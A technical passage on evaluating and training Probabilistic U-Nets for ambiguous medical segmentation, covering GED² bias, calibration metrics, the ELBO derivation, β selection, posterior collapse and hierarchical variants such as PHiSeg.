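The published results show this effect. The Probabilistic U-Net's GED² on LIDC-IDRI fell from 0.811 with one sample to 0.388 with four, 0.321 with eight and 0.287 with sixteen. Almost all of this fall comes from the estimator's bias at small sample counts, although Kohl and colleagues read it as a sign of better matching and more diversity. The first two scores imply a diversity of 0.564 and a score of 0.247 with unlimited samples, and these values predict scores of 0.318 with eight samples and 0.282 with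 sixteen. Going from 16 to 100 samples would lower the same model's score by another 0.03. Papers often use 16 samples, but anyone comparing two papers should check that they used the same number. Leaving out the self-pairs and dividing by n(n − 1) instead of n² removes the bias.

More samples cannot make up for too few annotators. The split in a panel of four often differs from the split among all radiologists, so a model that correctly leaves the nodule out of 25% of its samples would still average a GED² of about 0.09 over many such nodules, even with unlimited samples. This penalty is the same on average for every model, so the ranking of models still holds on a large test set, but the score for a single scan is not very informative.

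When an image has only one annotator's mask, a model scores best on it by returning that mask every time. Baru and colleagues report GED² on a set of heart scans with a single expert's masks, but leave their own index blank there because it needs at least two experts. If the annotator varies at random from image to image, a model that samples masks in the right proportions can still get the best GED² averaged over many images. If the same person draws every mask, GED² can only measure how well the model imitates that person.

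### Scores on different scales

Some papers report GED² with a distance other than 1 − IoU. *VALUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), a framework for testing uncertainty methods, uses 1 − Dice, and *Tyche* also builds its version on Dice. If a model always returns the same mask, and that mask has an IoU of 0.69 (a Dice of 0.82) with the only annotator's mask, GED² is 0.62 with IoU and 0.36 with Dice.

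If the distance between masks always lies between 0 and 1, GED² cannot exceed 2, because the first term is at most 2 and the other two are subtracted from it. A published value above 2 must use another scale, such as percentages or an unbounded distance, and cannot be compared with the values here. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures, gives the range of energy distance in general as zero to infinity. It also shows that energy distance is twice the squared maximum mean discrepancy. Some segmentation papers use the latter name for GED² itself, so values reported under that name can differ by a factor of two.

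Scales can differ even within one table. For another diversity score, Baru and colleagues list 97.9 for the Probabilistic U-Net and 0.995 to 0.997 for the other models in the same column. The 97.9 is presumably a percentage.

### Matching samples to annotators

The hierarchical paper by Kohl and colleagues proposes Hungarian-matched IoU as an alternative that is less likely to reward scattered errors. The method copies the masks in each set until both sets are the same size, so with 16 samples and four annotators, each annotator's mask appears four times. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total IoU, and the score is the average IoU over the pairs. Two blank masks count as a perfect match, and higher scores are better. *Ambiguity-aware Truncated Flow Matching for Ambiguous Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) still uses the score alongside GED².

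Wrong spots now score 0 whether or not they are scattered, but the score still doesn't show the direction of an error. For the nodule, a model that never samples absence and one that samples it half the time both match 12 of 16 pairs and score 0.75. The score also still depends on the number of samples, because chance makes the proportions uneven. A perfect model of the nodule would average about 0.84 with four samples and 0.92 with sixteen.

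Blank masks can also inflate the average. In the hierarchical paper, the Probabilistic U-Net's matched IoU was 0.50 on all the test images but 0.37 on those where all four annotators outlined a lesion. This is probably because a correct blank mask scores an IoU of 1, while a correct outline rarely does.

*Tyche* uses best-candidate Dice, which scores only the best-matching mask, for the case where a model proposes a few masks and a person picks one. This score does not depend on how often the model draws each mask, so one good sample among fifteen useless ones is enough for a high score. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026) reports a maximum Dice and a matched Dice together with GED². It adds a soft Dice, which compares the averaged prediction with the averaged annotation at several thresholds, because GED² does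 not measure agreement at individual voxels.

Reconstruction IoU tests whether the model can produce an annotator's mask at all. During training, the Probabilistic U-Net uses a posterior network, which takes both the scan and an annotator's mask and predicts which latent variables would produce that mask. To compute the score, developers give this network a test scan and its mask, use the mean of the predicted latent distribution to generate a segmentation, and measure its IoU with the original mask. Kohl and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on the fidelity of the samples. A low score means that the latent variables cannot carry the necessary detail, but a high score does not show that the model would ever produce the right mask for a new patient, for whom there is no annotator's mask to use as input.

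### Scores for uncertainty maps and probabilities

Normalized cross-correlation (NCC) compares two uncertainty maps. In the version that Kahl and colleagues use, the reference map a holds the variance of the annotators' labels at each pixel, which is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875, where three of four marked lesion. With b as the model's uncertainty map, and μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of each map over its n pixels,

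NCC = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(bᵢ − μ_b) / (σₐ σ_b)

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, from −1 to 1. It is high if the model is uncertain in the places where annotators disagree.

But NCC doesn't measure the size of the uncertainty. A model that leaves the nodule blank in 1% of samples and one that leaves it blank in 99% both get a perfect NCC of 1, because their variance maps have the same shape. If a model never leaves the nodule blank, it has no variance anywhere and its NCC is undefined. NCC also doesn't measure whether pixels vary together, so random speckle and coherent masks can score equally well.

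Expected calibration error (ECE) does test the size of the probabilities. It sorts pixels into bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction p̄ in each bin with the observed frequency f:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |p̄_b − f_b|

where n_b is the number of pixels in bin b and N is the total. If a model gives 28 nodule pixels a probability of 0.5 when 75% of annotators marked them, the error there is 0.25. In a crop of 128 by 128 pixels with an otherwise perfect background, the ECE is only 0.0004.

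*TwinTrack* (Kirscher, Ertl and colleagues, 2026) adjusted a model's probabilities for pancreatic tumours towards the share of annotators who marked each voxel. The plot of predicted against observed frequencies moved much closer to the ideal diagonal, but ECE fell only from 0.0156 to 0.0147, because easy background voxels filled the bin near zero.

Their ECE, set by the challenge they entered, also compares the model with each annotator separately and then averages the results. On a single scan, this can favour overconfidence. At the nodule, a prediction of 0.75 is off by 0.25 for three annotators and by 0.75 for the fourth, an average of 0.375. A prediction of 1 is exactly right for three annotators and off by 1 for the fourth, an average of only 0.25. The distortion shrinks if the bins pool many scans and the annotator who dissents varies from scan to scan.

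Researchers have tried several ways to limit the influence of the background:

- Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, compute ECE only in and just around the predicted and annotated tumour.
- Kahl and colleagues give every non-empty bin the same weight and call the result average calibration error.
- Christensen and colleagues set the edges of the bins so that each holds about the same number of pixels.

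These versions give different numbers for the same model, so ECE values from different papers are rarely comparable. None of them tests whole masks, so *Modeling Multimodal Aleatoric Uncertainty in Segmentation with Mixture of Stochastic Experts* (2022) uses ECE only to complement GED² and a matched IoU.

### Ranking unfamiliar scans and errors

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well an uncertainty score separates two groups. It equals the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if three familiar scans have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two out-of-distribution scans (unlike those in training) have 0.3 and 0.5, the out-of-distribution scan has the higher uncertainty in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC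 is 5/6, or 0.83.

This tests epistemic uncertainty, which none of the scores for sampled masks does. AUROC uses only the ranking of scans, so a high value does not provide a threshold for raising a warning or show that the uncertainty has a sensible scale. The result also depends on how the developer reduces each uncertainty map to one number per scan. Kahl and colleagues found that the sum over all pixels rises directly with object size. Christensen and colleagues warn that a model could then flag every large nodule as unfamiliar, and in their experiments they divide the sum by the border length.

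Shet and colleagues use AUROC differently, to test whether wrong voxels are more uncertain than right ones. They calculate it for each patient and then average, because pooling voxels across patients can reverse the result. If most errors come from scans on which the model is confident throughout, the wrong voxels can look less uncertain overall, even though they are more uncertain within each scan. They leave patients with no errors out of the average because those patients have no wrong voxels to rank against the right ones.

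### Settling the scores before training

The score should depend on how the clinic will use the masks. If a doctor will choose from a short list, best-candidate Dice for a list of that length is a reasonable main score. If software will use the samples as probabilities, the proportions of different masks matter most. For lung nodules, developers should then compare the share of blank samples with the share of blank annotations, grouping cases by how many annotators marked the nodule, and compute GED² separately for the non-empty masks. If the output is a tumour's volume, developers can score the predicted volume against the spread of the annotators' volumes, as Kirscher and colleagues do.

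Whichever score they choose, developers should fix the distance, the rule for blank masks and the number of samples before they see any results. They should also score a baseline that always returns the majority's mask. It gets a GED² of 0.125 on the nodule, which looks respectable even though the baseline represents no disagreement.

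## Building and training a Probabilistic U-Net

Kohl and colleagues built the Probabilistic U-Net by joining a U-Net to a conditional variational autoencoder. An autoencoder has one network that compresses its input to a few numbers and another that rebuilds the input from them. A variational autoencoder compresses the input to a probability distribution over those numbers, so it can generate new outputs from samples of that distribution. A conditional one also takes a second input. In the Probabilistic U-Net, the first input is an annotator's mask, the second is the scan, and the few numbers are the latent variable.

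### From one scan to many masks

Once the model is trained, producing a mask for a new scan takes five steps:

1. The U-Net processes the scan and produces 32 feature maps at full resolution.
2. The prior network processes the same scan and produces a mean and a standard deviation for each of six latent numbers.
3. The program draws the six numbers at random from that distribution.
4. It copies them to every pixel, which makes six maps that each hold one constant value, and stacks these on the 32 feature maps.
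5. Three 1×1 convolutions turn the 38 numbers at each pixel into class probabilities, and taking the likelier class at every pixel gives one mask.

A second mask for the same scan requires only steps 3 to 5.

The prior network has the same layout as the encoder half of the U-Net. It averages each of its last feature maps over the whole image, and one more convolution converts the averages into the means and standard deviations of an axis-aligned Gaussian. In this distribution, each latent number follows its own bell curve independently of the others. The distribution is P(z | X), where X is the scan and z is the latent variable.

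A 1×1 convolution combines the features at one pixel without using the neighbouring pixels. The masks are coherent because every pixel receives the same z. If z falls in a region that encodes absence, the lesion probability drops at all the nodule's pixels together. The probability of a whole mask Y is

p(Y | X) = ∫ P(z | X) ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | X, z) dz

where yᵢ is the label at pixel i. The pixels are independent for any one value of z, and averaging over z makes them vary together. If a programmer tossed a separate coin at each pixel in step 5 instead of taking the likelier class, the speckle would return wherever the probabilities were intermediate.

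Extra samples take little computation. If the three convolutions keep 32 feature maps until the output, they need about 2,300 multiplications per pixel. One three-by-three convolution with 32 input and 32 output maps needs 9,216, and the U-Net has more than twenty convolutional layers.

Kohl and colleagues added z at the end of the network to save this computation, but doing so also improved the results. When they attached z to the scan at the start instead, GED² was slightly better with one sample and much worse with several. They suspect that adding z late makes it easier for the network to produce different masks from the same image. The late position may also explain why six numbers are enough. As Valiuddin and colleagues point out in their review, the U-Net does most of the finding and outlining of structures, so z only has to encode how the masks of one image differ. However, six numbers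 shared by all pixels cannot describe much independent local variation, so later models use latent variables at several resolutions.

Keeping the prior network separate from the U-Net should help with 3D scans that are too large for the U-Net to process at once. The prior network can take in the entire scan while the U-Net processes it in blocks.

### Why training needs a second network

If a developer trained only these parts, by drawing z from the prior and comparing the output with a randomly chosen annotator's mask, the network could learn to ignore z. For the nodule that three of four radiologists outlined, the drawn z would be unrelated to the chosen mask, so a z that produced a blank mask would be compared with an outline three times out of four. The network could lower its loss by outputting 0.75 at every nodule pixel whatever the value of z, as a plain U-Net does.

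The posterior network receives the scan and one annotator's mask and outputs a Gaussian, Q(z | X, Y), over the latent values that should reproduce that mask. During training, z is sampled from Q instead of P. A blank mask and an outline can then map to different regions of the latent space, and the rest of the network can learn which kind of mask each region represents.

*Effect of latent space distribution on the segmentation of images* explains that developers discard the posterior network after training because a new patient has no annotator's mask. The prior network alone then supplies z. Training therefore has to make z informative enough to rebuild the mask while keeping Q close to P, so that samples from P fall in regions where the network has learned to produce sensible masks.

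A technical step makes this trainable. Networks learn by calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, which is awkward if a random draw stands in between. The standard solution, the reparameterization trick, writes each latent number as

z = μ + σε

where μ and σ are outputs of the posterior network and ε is random noise from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The randomness is then in ε, and changes in μ and σ affect the loss in a way the computer can calculate.

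### Deriving the loss

The aim of training is to make the annotators' masks probable, in other words to raise log p(Y | X). The integral above is hard to compute because it covers every possible z, and most values of z give the wrong mask. Multiplying and dividing by Q turns it into an average over draws from the posterior network:

log p(Y | X) = log E_Q[ p(Y | X, z) P(z | X) / Q(z | X, Y) ]

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Moving the logarithm inside therefore gives a lower bound:

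log p(Y | X) ≥ E_Q[ log p(Y | X, z) ] − KL(Q ‖ P)

Here KL(Q ‖ P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log Q − log P over draws from Q. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Baumgartner, Tezcan and colleagues (2019) note in *PHiSeg* that the gap between the two sides is also a KL divergence, between Q and the exact distribution of z given the scan and mask. Raising the bound can therefore make the masks more probable, bring Q closer to that exact distribution, or both.

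Training minimises the bound with its sign reversed and a weight β on the second term:

loss = E_Q[ −log p(Y | X, z) ] + β KL(Q ‖ P)

The first term is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the annotator's mask, summed over the pixels. It penalises a z that carries too little information to rebuild the mask. The KL term penalises a posterior that favours values of z that are unlikely under the prior. The loss is the bound when β = 1, and with other values it is a compromise that developers have to justify by results.

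For one latent number, with posterior mean μ and standard deviation σ and prior mean m and standard deviation s,

KL = ln(s/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²) / (2s²) − 1/2

If the posterior has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then KL = 0.693 + 0.625 − 0.5, or about 0.82 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). If all six latent numbers had these distributions, the penalty would be 4.9 nats. The penalty would fall to 0 if the posterior widened and shifted to match the prior, but z would then contain no information about the mask. It would also fall to 0 if the prior changed to match the posterior, which is possible because training also updates the prior network.

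### How the prior comes to cover the annotators' masks

Kohl and colleagues drew pairs of an image and an annotator at random during training. For the nodule, three of the four possible pairs pull the prior towards the latent region for outlines, and one pulls it towards the region for blank masks. Valiuddin, Viviers and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating and Improving Latent Density Segmentation Models for Aleatoric Uncertainty Quantification*, rewrite the bound in a way that shows where this leads. Averaged over the annotators of one image,

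average KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(Q̄ ‖ P) + I(Y; z | X)

where Q̄ is the average of the posteriors for the different masks. The last term is the mutual information between mask and latent variable, meaning how much z reveals about which mask the annotator drew. It does not contain the prior. The best prior is therefore the one closest to Q̄, in which each mask has a weight equal to its frequency among the annotators.

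A single Gaussian can only approximate that average. For example, if three posteriors over one latent number have mean 0, a fourth has mean 4, and all have standard deviation 0.5, the closest Gaussian has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.8. If values above 2 give a blank mask, 29% of draws will be blank, close to the correct 25%. But 37% of draws will fall between 1 and 3, where the network has had hardly any training examples. In practice, training can reshape the posteriors to reduce this mismatch. Still, Kohl and colleagues found that samples occasionally mixed two variants, which they traced to the borders between latent regions. *Generalized Probabilistic U-Net for medical image segementation* reports better GED² on LIDC-IDRI after replacing the single Gaussian with a mixture of Gaussians.

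The model learns to reproduce annotations according to how often they occur in the training data, so it learns oversights and personal habits as readily as real ambiguity. If one annotator in four habitually draws outlines too wide, the model will learn to draw about a quarter of its outlines too wide.

### The 2018 experiments on lung nodules

Kohl and colleagues divided the LIDC-IDRI patients into 722 for training, 144 for validation and 144 for testing, which gave 8,882, 1,996 and 1,992 images. They compared the Probabilistic U-Net with four other ways of producing several masks, all built on the same U-Net:

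- **Dropout U-Net:** the program switches off a random half of the activations in the innermost layers, both in training and when producing masks, so each run gives a different output.
- **Ensemble:** one separately trained U-Net supplies each sample.
- **Multi-head network:** a single U-Net has up to 16 output layers. For each training mask, the closest output gets 95% of the weight in the loss, which encourages the outputs to specialise.
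- **Image-to-image VAE:** this variational autoencoder uses the same fixed prior for every scan and feeds z into the start of the U-Net.

The Probabilistic U-Net had the lowest GED² with 4, 8 and 16 samples, reaching 0.29 with 16. Its advantage over the baselines at 16 samples had a p-value of around 10⁻¹³, but this probably overstates the evidence, because the test set has about 14 images per patient and neighbouring slices of one nodule are not independent. Czolbe and colleagues provided better evidence by reproducing the result with their own implementation, although dropout and an ensemble scored almost as well in their test.

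The baselines failed in different ways. Dropout mixed the variants pixel by pixel, which gave masks that no annotator would draw. Each member of the ensemble learned the most likely mask. The multi-head network could produce several variants but could not reproduce their frequencies, and its developers had to fix the number of outputs before training.

Kohl and colleagues also tested whether the samples could be used to identify the images the annotators disagreed about. For each image, they counted how many of 16 samples contained a lesion, then applied a threshold to that count to classify the image as disputed or undisputed. This method classified 73.6% of images correctly with the Probabilistic U-Net, 69.9% with the ensemble, and 67.8% with both the multi-head network and the image-to-image VAE. The tie suggests that 67.8% may be the share of disputed images, since calling every image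 disputed would give that accuracy. If so, the Probabilistic U-Net improved on that rule by only about six percentage points.

### Thirty-two planted variants

Four masks per nodule are too few to establish the true frequency of each variant. Kohl and colleagues therefore built a task with known frequencies from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs with every pixel labelled. They invented a duplicate for each of five classes, such as "car 2" for "car", and randomly switched all the pixels of a class to its duplicate, with probability 8/17 for sidewalks, 7/17 for people, 6/17 for cars, 5/17 for vegetation and 4/17 for roads. The five independent switches give 32 variants. The most common, with nothing switched, has a probability of 10.9%, and the rarest, with everything switched, 0.5%.

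They then drew 16 samples for each of the 500 test images and assigned each sample to the nearest variant. Among these 8,000 samples, the rarest variant should appear about 38 times. The Probabilistic U-Net produced all 32 variants at close to their true frequencies. The image-to-image VAE also produced every variant but got the frequencies badly wrong, and the other baselines missed some variants.

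The Cityscapes test is strong evidence that the model can learn rare alternatives and their average rates, but weaker evidence about medical scans. The switching probabilities were the same for every photograph, so a model could pass by learning one set of frequencies and applying it everywhere. The test therefore doesn't measure whether the prior network can predict from a scan of lung nodules that radiologists would split three to one on one spot and evenly on another.

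Even here the match was incomplete. GED² was 0.206 with 16 samples, and would still be about 0.16 after correcting for the small number of samples. Some of that must come from ordinary segmentation errors, which raise GED² even when the variants appear at the right rates.

### The annotator almost four standard deviations out

In an appendix, Kohl and colleagues show the latent space for one lung image that one of four annotators considered free of lesions. They trained a version of the model with only two latent dimensions so they could lay out its masks on a plane. One dimension roughly controlled the lesion's size, down to no lesion at all, and the other seemed to control its shape.

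They also used the posterior network to locate the four annotators' masks on this plane. The three outlines lay within one standard deviation of the prior's mean, while the blank mask lay almost four standard deviations from it.

In two dimensions, about 1 draw in 3,000 falls that far out. Blank samples would be more common, because the region that produces them starts closer to the centre. But for a quarter of samples to be blank, the edge of that region would have to be 0.67 standard deviations from the mean. An edge at two standard deviations would make 2.3% of samples blank, and an edge at three would make 0.13% blank. Kohl and colleagues describe the probability of absence in this example as relatively small, and say this is arguably in tune with one annotator in four seeing no lesion. However, a quarter is not that small, and a clinic drawing 16 samples might not get a single blank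 one.

The position also raised the loss. A posterior centred four standard deviations from the prior's mean incurs a KL penalty of at least 8 nats. In principle, a mask with a frequency of one in four needs to add only ln 4, or 1.4 nats, so training had not produced an efficient arrangement for this image.

One image and a two-number model cannot show how often this happens. Kohl and colleagues thought their samples generally agreed well with the annotators on disputed nodules, but they sometimes saw the opposite error on nodules that all four annotators had outlined, where the samples showed too much uncertainty about whether the nodule was there. An average over the test set could hide both errors.

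### Choosing β

Published values of β range widely. Kohl and colleagues used 1, while Czolbe and colleagues chose 0.0005 because it gave the lowest GED² on validation data. Part of the difference may come from how the software computes the cross-entropy. The bound uses the sum over all pixels, but many programs take the mean. In a crop of 128 by 128 pixels, the mean is 16,384 times smaller than the sum, so β has to shrink by the same factor to keep the same balance between the loss terms. If Czolbe and colleagues used the mean, their 0.0005 is equivalent to about 8 with the sum.

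Suppose the nodule covers 28 pixels and the three outlines are identical. Without using z, the network's best prediction is a probability of 0.75 at each of these pixels, which gives an average loss of 0.56 nats per pixel, or 15.7 nats in total. If z identifies which mask the annotator drew, the pixel loss can fall to almost 0, but the KL penalty for carrying that information is at least 0.56 nats on average. Using z therefore lowers the total loss only if β is below 28, the number of disputed pixels. If the software averages the pixel loss over the crop, this limit falls to 0.0017, and training with β = 1 would lead the network to ignore z.

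For the same reason, as β increases, the model first loses variation that involves few pixels, such as small nodules and slight edge shifts. A β that suits large tumours may therefore be too high for small ones.

If β is too low, the posterior network can place masks in latent regions that the prior hardly covers. Reconstructions from the posterior then look excellent, while samples from the prior are poor or lack some variants. A high reconstruction IoU together with a bad GED² is a sign of this.

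Developers should state whether they sum or average the loss over pixels, try values of β across several orders of magnitude, and choose one by the quality of samples from the prior. They should not compare values of β by training loss, because the definition of the loss changes with β. Choosing the value with the smallest KL divergence is worse, because the divergence is smallest when the model ignores z.

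### When the latent variable does nothing

*Posterior collapse* usually means that a model has learned to ignore its latent variable. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines it as the posterior equalling the prior for every input. The KL penalty is then 0, and z is noise. The Probabilistic U-Net can fail this way because the U-Net can produce a reasonable mask from the scan alone. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that the architecture lets the network bypass the random draw entirely.

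Liu and colleagues trained a Probabilistic U-Net as a baseline on magnetic resonance scans from 120 patients with nasopharyngeal tumours. Its samples were practically identical, even though four radiologists had outlined every training image. On the 1 − IoU scale, the average distance between two of the model's 50 samples was 0.0075, compared with 0.295 between two annotators' masks. Its GED² of 0.36 was barely better than the 0.37 and 0.38 of two models that gave the same mask for all annotators. An unsuitable β is one possible cause, but the scores alone are not enough to establish the cause.

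Partial collapse is harder to notice. In their 2023 experiments on LIDC-IDRI, Valiuddin and colleagues trained the model with four, five, six and seven latent dimensions. One minus the matched IoU, for which lower is better, was 0.45 each time. They also calculated an effective rank from the prior's standard deviations. This rank equals the number of latent dimensions if all the standard deviations are the same, and 1 if a single dimension has all the spread. It stayed below 2 throughout, which they read as a sign that the model used little of its latent space. Adding a loss term that evens out the dimensions improved matched IoU by up to 11% on the datasets they tested.

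The effective rank can be misleading, because the scale of a learned latent space is arbitrary. If training shrinks one latent number tenfold in both the prior and the posterior, the KL divergence does not change, and the next layer can multiply the number by ten to compensate. A dimension with little spread may still matter. The average KL divergence of each dimension is a better check, because a value near 0 means that the dimension carries almost no information about the mask. Developers can also vary one latent number at a time and see whether the mask changes.

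Latent size seems to matter much less than β. On Cityscapes, Kohl and colleagues found that three to five latent dimensions performed about as well as six, and on the lung images all the settings they tried gave similar results. Six is a reasonable default, and adding more dimensions is unlikely to fix samples that look too much alike.

### Overfitting and when to stop

Kohl and colleagues trained for 240,000 steps with 32 image–annotator pairs per step, so the network processed each pair about 216 times. They randomly rotated, stretched, sheared and bent the images, and cut a different 128-by-128 crop each time, to keep the network from memorising them. They lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ in five stages.

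In their 2023 experiments, Valiuddin and colleagues trained for up to 200 passes through the LIDC-IDRI data, but validation loss was usually lowest long before the end. Czolbe and colleagues stopped training most of their models after ten passes without improvement.

Validation loss is a convenient but incomplete signal for when to stop training. Part of it measures how well the model reconstructs masks that the posterior network has already received, so the loss can improve while samples from the prior get worse. Computing GED² and the share of blank samples on the validation scans every few epochs tests the model as a clinic would use it, by sampling from the prior. The validation scans must come from patients outside the training set, because adjacent slices of the same nodule are nearly identical.

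### Training with one mask per image

Most medical datasets have only one mask per image, and the model can perform much worse when trained on them. Baumgartner and colleagues trained the Probabilistic U-Net on LIDC-IDRI twice, once with all four masks and once with a single mask per image. They scored both versions against all the annotators, using 100 samples. With single masks, GED² worsened from 0.24 to 0.45, and in some cases the samples hardly varied. On a set of prostate scans with six annotators, it worsened from 0.13 to 0.22.

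Some of this loss is unavoidable if one person drew every mask, because the data contain no disagreement between people and the model can learn only from that person's inconsistency on similar scans. If many annotators share the work and each scan goes to one of them at random, the data still contain the frequencies, so about 25 of a hundred similar nodules would have blank masks. But the network then has to generalise from one scan to another, which requires more scans and makes it more likely to learn a single compromise mask.

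*Accuracy, Uncertainty, and Adaptability of Automatic Myocardial ASL Segmentation using Deep CNN* (Do, Guo and colleagues, 2018) applied the Probabilistic U-Net to magnetic resonance images of the heart muscle. The training set had 438 images with one reference mask each, and the test set had 144 images from six patients. The average of 128 samples from the Probabilistic U-Net had a Dice score of 0.86, compared with 0.91 for a dropout U-Net. For the Probabilistic U-Net, the variation in the pixels only weakly predicted how much the Dice score varied between samples (R² = 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation). The relation was stronger for the dropout U-Net (R² = 0.64). The two models' uncertainty scores were unrelated.

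The comparison was uneven because the dropout network trained directly on the Dice score, while the Probabilistic U-Net trained on cross-entropy for only about 5,400 steps. Do and colleagues also tried seven values of β between 0.1 and 10 and chose 10 because it gave the lowest validation loss and KL divergence. This rule favours a model that ignores its latent variable. Baumgartner and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when they trained on single masks. On LIDC-IDRI, the averaged samples had a Dice score of 0.52 with the chosen annotator, compared with 0.53 for a plain U-Net.

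Neither experiment supports choosing a Probabilistic U-Net over a plain U-Net when each image has one mask and the same person drew every mask. The plain U-Net is simpler and about as accurate, and the spread of the Probabilistic U-Net's samples would not represent the opinions of other experts.

### How many samples to draw

If a variant has probability p, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, the chance that 16 draws all miss it is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%.

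| Probability of the variant | Chance that 16 draws miss it | Draws needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 19% | 29 |
| 5% | 44% | 59 |
| 1% | 85% | 299 |

Sixteen samples are therefore enough to show that a quarter of radiologists might leave a nodule out, but not to find unusual interpretations. They also estimate frequency only roughly. A variant with a probability of 25% appears in four of 16 draws on average, and the standard error of its estimated frequency is 11 percentage points, falling to about 4 points with 100 draws. Do and colleagues similarly needed around 100 runs for a stable uncertainty score, although they tested this with dropout.

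With dropout, each sample requires running the whole network again. The Probabilistic U-Net repeats only its last three small layers, so drawing 100 or even 300 samples is practical, and there is little reason to stop at 16 except to compare with published scores. But these calculations use the model's own probabilities, which can be wrong. If a quarter of radiologists would leave the mask blank but the model gives a blank mask a probability of 0.13%, 100 draws will miss it 88% of the time.

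## Choosing a richer model when the samples are too coarse

The Probabilistic U-Net draws six random numbers for each mask and copies them to every pixel. These numbers can control whether a nodule appears, but the masks tend to have smooth, rounded edges even where the annotators drew irregular ones. Kohl and colleagues call these masks "blobby". When they retrained the model on LIDC-IDRI, its reconstruction IoU was only 0.75, even though the posterior network had the annotator's outline as input. The model lost much of that outline, and drawing more samples cannot fix this.

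The other weakness appears when a scan contains several lesions. Suppose it shows two similar nodules, and three in four radiologists would outline each one, independently of the other. Both nodules should appear in 56% of masks, exactly one in 38%, and neither in 6%. If a single random number determines whether the model draws both nodules or neither, it would draw both in 75% of its samples and neither in 25%. The probability at every pixel would be correct, but the model would overstate the chance of a mask with no lesions by a factor of four.

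In the 2018 test on street scenes, six random numbers shared by all pixels could make five classes change independently. But each change applied to a whole class, and the U-Net's features distinguish classes such as road and car. Two nodules have similar features, and the last convolutions process one pixel at a time, so their input contains little that would make the same random numbers affect the two nodules differently.

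### Latent variables at several resolutions

The Hierarchical Probabilistic U-Net replaces the single vector with four grids of latent numbers, measuring 1×1, 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8, for a total of 85 numbers. In a crop of 128 by 128 pixels, each number in the finest grid corresponds to a square 16 pixels wide, so two nodules further apart than that have separate latent numbers.

The network draws the grids from coarse to fine. At the coarsest resolution, the U-Net's decoder predicts a mean and a standard deviation, draws a number, and adds it to its features as an extra map. It then enlarges the features and repeats the process at the next resolution. For grid *i*,

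zᵢ ~ N(μᵢ(z_<ᵢ, X), σᵢ²(z_<ᵢ, X))

where X is the scan and z_<ᵢ stands for all the coarser grids. A coarse draw that removes the nodule can therefore influence every finer draw. The decoder predicts these distributions itself, so the model needs no separate prior network. A second mask for the same scan requires another run of the decoder but not of the encoder.

Kohl and colleagues examined what each grid had learned by sampling it while fixing the others at their predicted means. Sampling the coarsest grid made whole lesions appear and disappear, while sampling the finest mostly changed the edges. The network learned this division on its own, probably because the KL penalty is lower if it encodes a yes-or-no decision once than if it repeats the decision in many local numbers.

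The standard loss, with its fixed weight β on the KL term, gave poorly trained priors in this model. Kohl and colleagues replaced it with GECO, a constrained loss:

loss = λ (R − κ) + KL

R is the reconstruction error, κ is a target the developer sets for it, and λ is a weight that changes during training. While R is above κ, λ grows and training mainly improves the reconstruction of the annotators' masks. Once R reaches the target, λ falls and training mainly brings the prior and posterior together. The developer still has to choose κ, but it is simply the acceptable error per pixel (0.05 in these experiments). If κ is lower than the network can achieve, λ keeps growing and the prior is never properly trained.

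They also computed R from only the worst 2% of pixels in each batch, so that easy background did not swamp the lesions.

The comparison below uses the 2018 paper's split of patients into training and test sets, with ten training runs per model. The subset contains the 638 test images, out of 1,992, in which all four annotators outlined a lesion.

| | Probabilistic U-Net | Hierarchical version |
|---|---|---|
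| Reconstruction IoU | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Matched IoU, all test images | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Matched IoU, subset | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| GED², all test images | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| GED², subset | 0.52 | 0.38 |

The richer model improves GED² modestly over the whole LIDC-IDRI test set and much more on the subset. This fits how the score behaves on this dataset. Blank masks dominate it, and a single global vector can already produce them, so the richer model mainly improves the outlines.

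The researchers also retrained the model with parts removed, and the results suggest that the hierarchy itself matters. With all 85 numbers at the coarsest level, reconstruction IoU was still 0.94, but GED² worsened to 0.40. With only the 8×8 grid, reconstruction IoU stayed at 0.97 and GED² was 0.34. Both versions could rebuild masks they were given, but neither sampled new ones in the right proportions. Removing the focus on the worst pixels lowered reconstruction IoU to 0.94 and left GED² at 0.27.

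LIDC-IDRI hardly tests whether a model can vary separate regions independently, because each crop centres on one lesion. Kohl and colleagues tested this on electron microscope images of mouse brain tissue. They gave every nerve cell in an image a random label from 1 to 15, so the model had to choose labels separately for neighbouring cells while keeping each cell uniform. The hierarchical model reached a reconstruction IoU of 0.60, compared with 0.13 for a Probabilistic U-Net with the same number of latent values. When they combined 16 samples to separate the cells, the error in grouping pixels was 0.06 for the hierarchical model and 0.52 for the Probabilistic U-Net. The demonstration is convincing, although the ambiguity came from the random labels and not from any real disagreement about the cells.

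### PHiSeg

Baumgartner and colleagues developed a similar hierarchy in parallel. Their model, PHiSeg, places a latent variable at every skip connection, with two numbers at each position. For a 128-by-128 crop, its five levels contain 43,648 latent numbers, compared with 85 in the Hierarchical Probabilistic U-Net. PHiSeg first draws a rough mask at low resolution, and each finer level adds corrections to it.

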